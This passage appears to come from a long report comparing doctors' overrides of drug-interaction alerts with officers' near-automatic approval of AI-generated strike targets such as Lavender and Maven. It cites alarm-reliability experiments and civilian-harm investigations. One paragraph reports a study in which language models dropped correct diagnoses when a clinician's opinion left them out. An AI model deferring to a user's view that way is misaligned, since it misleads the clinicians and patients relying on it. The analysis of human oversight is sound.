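The hepatitis C alert fits poorly with the simplest form of the theory. It was also a machine proposal that needed a clinician's consent, yet clinicians did not order the test for more than half of the patients. The two versions differed in what happened if clinicians left the software's setting alone, which meant no test under the alert and a test under the default.

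By that standard, most target review resembles the alert. An officer had to approve a recommendation from Lavender before anything happened, so doing nothing would have spared the target. The ticked box is more like a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which fires unless a soldier stops it.

So if officers approved nearly every target, something other than the software's setting must have made approval the easy response. It was most likely the organization, since the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists in advance, according to the account that Longreads reprinted. If commanders have endorsed a list and are waiting for targets, approval is routine and refusal needs an explanation, even though the software requires a click for each strike. The theory therefore works better as a claim about which response is easiest for the reviewer. Who proposes first affects that, but so do the software's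 settings and the reviewer's superiors.

### Deciding before or after seeing the machine's answer

Some experiments vary only the order. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI's answers along with the image. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise it.

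When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided before seeing it. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which it had disagreed with the AI. This resembles how doctors respond to drug alerts. Sticking with their first answers wasn't obviously wise, because the AI was correct on about 94% of the findings and the radiologists who decided first were correct on about 90%.

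On findings that experts usually agree about, seeing the AI's answers first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites other experiments in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but Fogliato and colleagues mention one earlier study of their own that found no such effect.

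The experiment supports the idea that people defend their first answer, but order changed agreement by only six percentage points. For findings that needed urgent care, the difference was two points (67% against 65%). The researchers made the urgent-care comparison after seeing the data, and the groups were small. Still, if order matters least when a mistake is dangerous, it can explain little about how officers approve strikes.

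Physicians in a later trial were far more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and an AI that offered either a first or a second opinion. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance, though the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. After the doctors who had answered first read the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, so they must have changed something in at least 64 of the 147.

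The form of the machine's objection may explain why these doctors changed their answers and the radiologists didn't. The radiologists saw a flag and a confidence score. The doctors read a comparison of the two opinions, with comments on each, and then had to keep or revise their answers. They also had an hour for a handful of hard cases, with no patient waiting. A typical drug alert is more like the flag, so commitment to a first answer could be strong in prescribing without being strong everywhere.

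A first proposal can also sway a machine. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When that opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists, even though they were told to analyze the case independently. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Effort and pride presumably don't explain this effect. Conventional drug-interaction software avoids the problem because it checks the drugs against a fixed set of rules and doesn't receive the doctor's reasoning.

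### Warnings against an attack

The military equivalent of a drug alert would be a warning against an attack that people have already chosen or begun. Minab may have been such a case, if commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence. Official investigations describe two other such cases in more detail.

In October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they mistook for a government compound that the Taliban had taken over. The military's investigation counted 30 civilian deaths. The crew had the right coordinates, but after they swerved to avoid a suspected missile, their sensors pointed to an open field. They asked for a physical description of the target and picked the hospital, the largest building nearby. When the plane returned to its original orbit, the targeting system pointed to the correct compound.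 According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew "remained fixated on the physical description".

The crew chose the target first, and their choice stood even though the machine pointed elsewhere. Headquarters could have stopped them. A minute before firing, the crew sent it the hospital's coordinates, but nobody there noticed that they matched an entry on the no-strike list. Mother Jones' *A Stunning Series of Screw-Ups Led to October's US Strike* (2015) adds that the crew had taken off without that list. Twelve minutes after headquarters acknowledged that the gunship was about to fire, someone phoned to report that the hospital was under attack, and officers spent about 20 minutes verifying the report.

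Commitment is only one explanation for what the crew did. Their targeting system had just led them to an empty field, which gave them a reason to doubt it. They questioned the target more than once. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training document on the strike, the controller on the ground answered their questions with "affirm". The crew didn't know that he couldn't see the building.

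In the second case, in the Red Sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets that its crew had mistaken for anti-ship missiles. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet. It would have mattered for a third jet, which the ship was also tracking as a target but never fired on.

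Investigators thought people could have prevented the shootdown before the first launch. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time but failed to give "forceful backup", meaning they didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also blamed the crew for trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much. The crew therefore accepted bad information and then nobody stopped the resulting attack, and both steps fit the theory. But the crew were also working with faulty identification equipment during a real drone and missile attack, and confusion alone might have caused the same delay.

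These cases show that objections to an attack can fail, but not how often they do, since successful objections rarely become public.

### What the order of proposals leaves unexplained

Doctors always propose first when prescribing drugs, yet they heed some warnings far more than others. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a German-language prescribing system, AiDKlinik, in which doctors accepted 85.7% of alerts about drugs that patients must not take with simvastatin. They accepted 65.3% of alerts about drugs that are dangerous for patients with high potassium, and 25.1% of alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for people over 65. Doctors proposed first in all three cases, so the order can't explain the 60-point gap. They must have been responding to something about the warnings themselves, such as how serious the danger was or how easily they could switch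 drugs.

People can also change how they respond to a tool even when the order of decisions stays the same. When Penda introduced its warning system, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, the most serious kind, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. After Penda made the tool more reliable and encouraged clinicians to use it, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Clinicians still made the first decision, but they had become much more willing to revise it.

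The theory also does not easily explain the remaining gap between 20% and almost zero. When hospital software proposed an order first, even with the order already ticked, about 10% to 44% of the cases in the table ended without it. Some of those patients refused, and some clinicians may never have opened the relevant screen, so clinicians turned down fewer proposals than these figures suggest. Even so, the medical studies give no reason to think that people accept nearly everything merely because a machine proposed it.

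Part of the gap may come from poor evidence, because officers who called their work a "rubber stamp" could have been rejecting one target in a hundred or one in twenty. At one in twenty, they would have changed a larger share of the machine's proposals than the drug alerts in Riyadh changed of prescriptions. If the true rate was close to zero, the order of proposals explains at most part of the officers' compliance, and the rest must come from what they believed about the targets or what would have happened to them if they had refused.

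## How far do error rates and the costs of mistakes explain the difference?

A reviewer who has found that nearly all of a machine's warnings are false has good reason to dismiss the next one, just as a reviewer who has found that nearly all of its targets are correct has reason to approve the next one. Doctors and officers may therefore behave differently because the software they review has such different records. This difference in records accounts for a large part of the contrast. The consequences of mistakes don't explain it, because they give doctors a reason to heed more warnings and officers a reason to reject more targets.

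### Why good software can give mostly false warnings

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study alarms, separates two properties of anything that detects danger from unclear evidence. Sensitivity is how well a detector tells real cases from harmless ones. The threshold is how much evidence it needs before it gives a warning. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. Only better sensitivity can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

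The share of warnings that turn out to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among all the cases checked. If b is the base rate, H the share of real cases that set off a warning, and F the share of harmless cases that do, then:

positive predictive value = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, the test flags eight of the ten and 99 of the other 990, so only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. Physicians often answer 80% instead.

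The same machine's alarms can be right much more often in one place than in another, because the share that are true depends partly on how common faults are. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, simulated a factory alarm that caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. With those rates, 10% of its alarms are true if about 5% of the products are faulty, and 90% are true if about 82% are faulty.

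Drug-interaction software combines a low base rate with a cautious threshold for warnings. Any particular pair of drugs rarely causes serious harm. The vendor in effect sets the threshold when it decides which interactions to include in its rules. If it leaves out an interaction that later injures someone, it may be sued, while an unnecessary warning costs it almost nothing and takes up the doctor's time. A vendor that fears liability will therefore include doubtful interactions.

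Suppose 50 of 10,000 drug orders are dangerous. Strict rules might catch 30 of them and give 120 false alarms, so 20% of the warnings would be correct. Broader rules might catch 45 but give 1,455 false alarms, so only 3% would be correct. The broader rules would catch 15 more dangerous orders, but doctors would have to handle 1,335 more false alarms.

Whether a warning counts as false depends on the standard used. In Riyadh, most of the sampled interaction alerts were correct by their own rules, but doctors were right to override them. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a similar category of "nuisances" in air traffic control, where the system works as configured but doesn't detect that the controller has already dealt with the problem. A doctor who has already arranged a blood test gets the same kind of warning.

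### What heeding every drug warning would cost

The strictest standard is whether the patient came to harm. In the five Australian hospitals that Baysari and colleagues studied, 200 of 37,229 potential drug interactions did harm, or about one in 186. If doctors had changed the order every time, they would have made about 185 needless changes for each one that could have prevented harm. Heeding every warning is therefore worthwhile only if the harm avoided is more than about 185 times as bad as a needless change.

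This assumes that heeding the warning always prevents the harm. If heeding it worked only half the time, the ratio would be about 371. But staff in these hospitals were presumably already taking precautions with some risky combinations, so the danger might have been greater if no one had. The pharmacists also identified the interactions from patients' charts. A hospital that shows alerts only for the most dangerous drug pairs should have a better ratio.

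Whether a ratio of 185 can be justified depends on the drugs. Making 185 switches between two equally good cholesterol drugs is surely worth it to prevent a fatal hemorrhage, but probably not to prevent a day of dizziness. Some needless changes also cause harm, as in the warfarin trial that ended early.

This calculation assumes that doctors heed every warning, but they can choose which ones to heed. If a particular drug combination harms one patient in ten, heeding the warning is worthwhile as long as the harm is more than nine times as bad as a needless change. Doctors can also respond in less burdensome ways than changing the order. If a blood test prevented the harm just as well with a tenth of the burden, ordering one after every warning would be worthwhile once the harm was about 18 times as bad as a needless change. But the test helps only if it is done, and in Boston doctors did the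 monitoring they had promised only about a third of the time.

Very high override rates can therefore be consistent with good care. A doctor who overrides 97% of warnings still heeds five or six out of every 186, which would be enough to include the harmful one if the doctor could tell which it was.

### What approving every target would cost

Officers reportedly believed that Lavender misidentified about 10% of the people it marked, or one for every nine it identified correctly. At that rate, approving every name without examination is better than striking nobody only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a correct strike is valuable to the army.

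The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that each target is lawful, and it doesn't let them offset the killing of a misidentified civilian against nine lawful strikes. A high rate of correct outputs still encourages approval, because an officer who approves a name without looking at the file will usually be right. Each approval therefore seems safe, even though approving every name this way is sure to kill people by mistake.

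The number of mistakes depends on the length of the list. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean up to 3,700 mistakes. The army did not necessarily attack everyone marked, so this isn't an estimate of how many misidentified people it attacked. It also leaves out relatives and neighbors who were not on the list but died in strikes on people's homes.

Comparing blanket approval with striking nobody also leaves out the option of checking the names. Even a mediocre check could be worthwhile. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If officers did equally well with 100 names, ten of them wrong, they would reject four or five of the wrong names and nine of the 90 correct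 ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking would then be better than approving everything if a wrong strike is more than about twice as bad as a correct one is good. If it is between two and nine times as bad, approving everything would still be better than striking nobody, but checking would be better than either.

A claim that targeting software is "90% accurate" can also be misleading, because real targets are rare in a civilian population. Suppose software rates two million people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. If it correctly marks 90% of the members and wrongly marks only 1% of everyone else, the list will contain 27,000 members and 19,700 other people, so about 42% of the names will be wrong. For 90% of the names to be correct, the false alarm rate must be much lower, and that percentage may fall if commanders lower the threshold to get more names.

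Weighing the likelihood of each mistake against its harm doesn't justify what reviewers reportedly do in either field. In medicine, missing a real danger is usually worse than changing a prescription needlessly, so doctors should heed some warnings that are probably false. In targeting, a false identification can kill a civilian, so officers should reject some names that are probably correct. But these choices can mean extra work or explanations to a commander, which encourages doctors to override warnings and officers to approve names.

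### How people respond to alarms of known accuracy

Laboratory experiments can show how a machine's record affects people's responses when nothing else differs. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates performed a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

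Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones and both kinds of error are equally bad. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. If 10% are true, ignoring all of them gives 90% correct decisions and matching gives 82%. A rational person in this position should therefore respond to every alarm or to none, so a very high override or approval rate can be a sensible response to uncertainty.

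Manzey and colleagues found more extreme behavior than Bliss and colleagues had. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while responding to the factory alarm, and couldn't check whether an alarm was true. In the second, another 80 students could check each alarm against data that were always right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic.

| Share of products that were faulty (approximate) | Share of alarms that were true | Students who could not check | Students who could check |
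|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Eventually responded to about 16% of alarms | Checked nearly all alarms |
| 18% | 30% | Some ignored nearly all alarms, others responded to about half | Checked nearly all alarms |
| 33% | 50% | Most responded to some alarms and ignored others | Checked most alarms |
| 54% | 70% | Eventually responded to almost all alarms | Checked more often than they accepted alarms unchecked |
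| 82% | 90% | Eventually responded to almost all alarms | Accepted alarms unchecked more often than they checked them |

The students who could check made better decisions when more of the alarms were false. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to 87% when 90% were true. Although the researchers had made both kinds of error equally costly, most students accepted a 10% risk of acting needlessly when 90% of alarms were true. When only 10% were true, they checked almost every alarm to avoid the same risk of missing a fault.

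The group with 90% true alarms is the nearest experimental parallel to the officers who reviewed Lavender's list. Both faced the same error rate and could have checked the underlying data, but often didn't. In the factory, though, a needless response meant reworking a sound product, while with a target list it could mean killing someone. People might check more carefully when a life is at stake, or they might still fear missing a target more than responding needlessly.

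Doctors fit the second experiment less well. The students kept checking even when 90% of alarms were false, but doctors often close an alert within seconds, although they can look at the patient's chart. One reason may be that far fewer than 10% of potential drug interactions do harm. Doctors also see alerts for years, while the students' two test sessions lasted about 13 minutes each. Workload may matter too. Students in a third experiment kept checking even though a check took nearly twice as long, but in a fourth, the benefit of access to the data depended on how many other tasks they had. A low positive predictive value may therefore not be enough to make people ignore warnings if they have the time and means to check them.

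### False alarms do more damage than misses

Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), distinguished compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means not acting when it is silent. In Meyer's experiment, students partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

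Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. They had 32 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Some students had an aid that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. Others had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both aids were right in 60% of trials.

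Students whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose aid missed failures and 0.8 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than both of those groups at telling failures from normal readings. Even when the alarm was silent, they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Each group had about eight people, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that a vendor's cautious threshold can make people worse at finding real dangers than they would be without the software.

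Despite the false alarms, the students still responded to 93% of the true ones. They also accepted about a third of the false ones. The delay suggests they were checking. They seem more like the careful doctors who find alerts exhausting than the ones who click past them.

### Looking for something rare

Even a reviewer who examines each case can miss errors, because people often overlook things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

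*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The increase in the evidence they needed was larger when they learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because they were so often told that there had been no target. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

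This could produce opposite habits in the two fields. Doctors rarely see a warning that matters, while an officer with a list that is 90% correct rarely sees a name that doesn't belong there. If both raise their threshold for reporting the rare case, the doctor will override too many warnings and the officer will approve too many targets. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, so applying it to prescriptions or intelligence files is an inference.

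A machine's output can make rare cases even harder to find. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical training to search 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of its flags were correct. Across four versions of the experiment, participants missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged, and they reported more cancers in healthy images that it had flagged. In one version, however, they missed more of the cancers that the aid had flagged. Participants were more likely to follow the aid in missing a cancer when every image carried a message, including ones such as "Cancer Absent", than when the aid marked only suspicious images.

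The participants were told only that the aid would sometimes be wrong, which is about as much as many users of real software know.

### Recent tests with AI advice

People adjust only partly to a machine's record, so they benefit less from a more accurate AI than they would if they adjusted fully. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting whether someone would be arrested again. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

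Those figures show that people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. People mostly stuck to their own answers and were right in only about 52%, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little and were also poor at recognizing its mistakes. A reviewer who is poor at recognizing mistakes can't fix that by becoming more trusting or more skeptical, because either change reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

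Doctors also find it hard to spot errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Noticing an error may not be enough. The experts in *EduPanel* were much less likely to agree with the AI's mistakes than with its correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% and 17%).

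People may find it especially hard to judge a machine whose outputs are skewed toward one answer. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from an AI. People were worse at deciding when to rely on the AI if it had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. With a version trained on balanced data, they improved over time. The experiment didn't test software that nearly always warns or nearly always finds a target, but such software might cause similar difficulty.

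### How much of each pattern is reasonable

Even flawless reviewers would reject far more drug warnings than targets. In Boston, doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts, and experts judged 68% of the sampled overrides appropriate, so at least 41% of alerts seem to have deserved an override. In Leuven, where pharmacists used a more lenient test, that share was about 85%. If 10% of Lavender's names were wrong, a flawless reviewer would have rejected 10%. Flawless reviewers' rejection rates in the two fields would therefore have differed by between 31 and 75 percentage points.

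If officers rejected almost nothing, the gap was about 60 percentage points for Boston and 88 for Leuven. The difference in the machines' accuracy would then account for about half of the Boston gap and 85% of the Leuven gap. These figures are rough because the Boston experts graded only the heaviest overriders and the 10% comes from unnamed officers. They still suggest that accuracy explains more of the contrast than soldiers' temperament or the order of proposals does.

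Most drug-warning overrides are probably a reasonable response to poor warnings. But clinicians should still pick out the few warnings that matter, and they failed to do so in the 88 anticoagulant cases in Leuven, which a short look at the medication list could have caught.

If Lavender's list was mostly correct, we would expect a low rejection rate, but a rate near zero is too low. The machine's record may explain why officers expected few mistakes, but it doesn't make a 20-second check reasonable when missing an error could kill a civilian and the evidence was available.

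If Maven was still right only about 60% of the time, its record would be an even weaker reason to accept everything it produced. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues checked most alarms when 50% or 70% of them were true.

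## What does each reviewer know, and what do they learn afterwards?

Students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments could find out in eight seconds whether an alarm was true. Doctors and officers can rarely check so easily. Their situations also differ from each other in what the reviewer knows apart from the machine's output, whether anyone reports back on mistakes, and who gets the blame. Any of these differences could explain part of why doctors override and officers approve, beyond what the machines' error rates explain. But most of the evidence comes from records and testimony, and few experiments have changed one condition while holding the others constant.

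### Grounds for disagreeing

A doctor who dismisses a drug warning often has information that the software doesn't use. The doctor may have treated the patient for years, can look up last week's potassium level, and can ask whether the patient still takes the older drug. Many of the override reasons that Wright and colleagues collected amount to claims that the alert was inaccurate. In Boston, the patient's chart often contained a reason for the override even when the doctor hadn't entered one.

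The menus are weaker evidence of what doctors knew. The ten sites offered between three and 100 reasons each, and some of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Doctors with three options may have to pick one that is only roughly true, while those with 100 may take the first that looks acceptable. A doctor covering a colleague's patients at night may also know little beyond what is on the screen.

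Target reviewers seem to have less information, although armies publish little about what reviewers see. The IDF says its analysts examine the basis for each suggestion and consult other sources, but an Israeli intelligence source quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) described having "zero added-value as a human". Brian Hudson argues in an opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), that people are not exercising independent judgment when they see only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. CSIS describes Maven's operators as seeing more than that, because they have the video as well as the yellow box. They can check that the object is a truck, but the video may not show who is driving it.

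This problem arose in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about the people inside, and the observers, having missed the vehicle, had no earlier judgment of their own to compare with Maven's output.

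Consulting a second source helps only if it doesn't rely on the same data as the first. If the target list, the map and the strike plan all draw on one outdated database entry, as may have happened in Minab, a reviewer can check all three, find that they agree, and still miss the error.

Software could also give reviewers more grounds for refusal. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says she thinks AI could help militaries improve their record. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), a Pentagon center used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians in an area. In an Army exercise, a separate AI assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%, but that figure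 doesn't show whether the assessments were right or changed anyone's mind.

The American military has also assigned people to disagree. Its doctrine defines a red team as a group that can independently explore alternatives to a plan. In its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, the Pentagon intended red teams to help prevent mistaken identifications, according to its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026). The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that civilian-harm staff sometimes played this role by pushing back on strikes. In early 2025, US Central Command warned in a memo that cutting those staff would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Commanders evidently valued the independent view, though the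 memo's warning was a judgment based on experience rather than measurement.

### What doctors learn from their overrides

Doctors who override alerts mostly see nothing happen. In the Australian hospitals that Baysari and colleagues studied, about one potential interaction in 186 caused harm. At that rate, a doctor who overrode 100 alerts would have a 58% chance of harming nobody. The doctor might also miss any harm that did occur, because a patient who starts bleeding three weeks later may go to another hospital, where staff may blame an underlying illness. Doctors therefore learn from experience that overriding is safe. They are usually right, but they may also override the few alerts for which it isn't.

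A doctor who heeds a warning learns even less. If the patient stays well, the doctor knows that changing the order took ten minutes but can't tell whether it prevented a hemorrhage.

This explanation is plausible, but the usual data can't confirm it. The New York clinicians who kept overriding repeats of the same alert may have learned from the absence of harm, or they may have been repeating a sound first decision.

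### What armies learn from their strikes

An officer who approves a strike can often find out whether the weapon hit. The video may show a building collapse, but it seldom shows who was inside or whether they belonged to an armed group. *Mistakes in War*, a 2024 study, lists overreliance on inadequate video among the weaknesses of American casualty investigations.

American operations in Somalia show how little an army can learn from its strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids there, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but the command accepted none of them. When Amnesty International presented its own findings,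 the command replied that the dead were militants. The Intercept (2019) reported that none of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the attacks. A command that classifies the dead without talking to witnesses risks confirming its own mistakes about who they were.

#### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of the same campaign. Manson reports that Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The death counts are minimums. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results.

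| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, or 35 more than before. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to somewhat more than 30 of 153, but that difference could be due to chance.

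The comparison can't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Maven may have played no part in many of the 153. The analysis also doesn't include a similar campaign without Maven for comparison.

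The Intercept finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who claim it did, but the figures don't rule out a modest benefit that was outweighed by the effect of looser rules. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

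The analysis is better evidence about feedback than about Maven. As of February 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths from the two years after Maven arrived, while Airwars now counts at least 79 for the same period. If Airwars is right, anyone who relied on the command's public findings would have learned of fewer than 3% of those deaths.

#### From a death to a recommendation

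An army that admits killing a civilian may still not learn which recommendation was wrong. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and sent his family a letter of condolence almost a year after his death. Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

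Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says they have not covered the technology behind the choice of target. Officers can use such assessments to correct a casualty count, but not to learn which of Maven's labels to distrust. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's computer vision, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure could help investigators trace a mistake if it stays attached until someone records the strike.

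#### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon began building a better system for learning from civilian harm in 2022, then dismantled much of it. According to the DoD Inspector General, a shared database of incidents was on track for first use in October 2025 when the Army stopped funding it. The Intercept reports that the center responsible for research and training on civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten or 16 people, depending on the source, to one. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions that American forces had used in Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there.

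These cuts came years after the weak feedback in Somalia, so they can't explain it. The program also had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found that its steering committee didn't say which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024. Defense One reports that in April 2026 a senior official proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size.

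Outsiders now supply some of the missing feedback. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that three strikes in Yemen some 16 months earlier had killed 153 civilians, 80 of them at a port and 68 at a detention center. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). It had documented at least 30 incidents and at least 224 deaths in that campaign, so the Pentagon accepted about two-thirds of the deaths but only about a tenth of the incidents. A reviewer whose mistake killed one or two people would be unlikely to hear about it this way.

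Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, has long argued that armies should study such cases. In CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), he and Andrew Ilachinski describe a cycle of protection that runs from an operation's mandate and planning through its execution to assessment, response and learning. They argue that armies should seek to protect civilians at every stage, "not just at the 'trigger pull'". They don't rank checking afterwards above the other stages, but without it an army can't tell which stage failed and needs repair. The report builds on an analysis of several thousand incidents. Lawfare reports that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan to misidentification. An army that had assumed most civilian deaths came from blasts hitting bystanders would have been trying to fix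 the wrong problem.

### Who gets the blame

A doctor who overrides a warning leaves a record of having received it. In an American malpractice suit, an injured patient has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury, and a record of dismissing a warning about that injury weakens the doctor's defense. A doctor who heeds the warning and withholds a useful drug can also be sued, but can cite the warning in defense. Fear of liability should therefore push doctors to heed warnings. They override most of them, so that fear can't be the main cause of the overrides.

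Doctors' fear of being sued may be weak for good reason. A suit requires an injury, injuries are rare, and a doctor can argue that competent colleagues dismiss the same warning every day. Delay, in contrast, affects doctors immediately, because a patient is waiting and the order is unfinished. The menu of override reasons may also make it unclear who is responsible. Wright and colleagues found that some reasons leave the problem to another person, although other users often can't see which reason the doctor chose.

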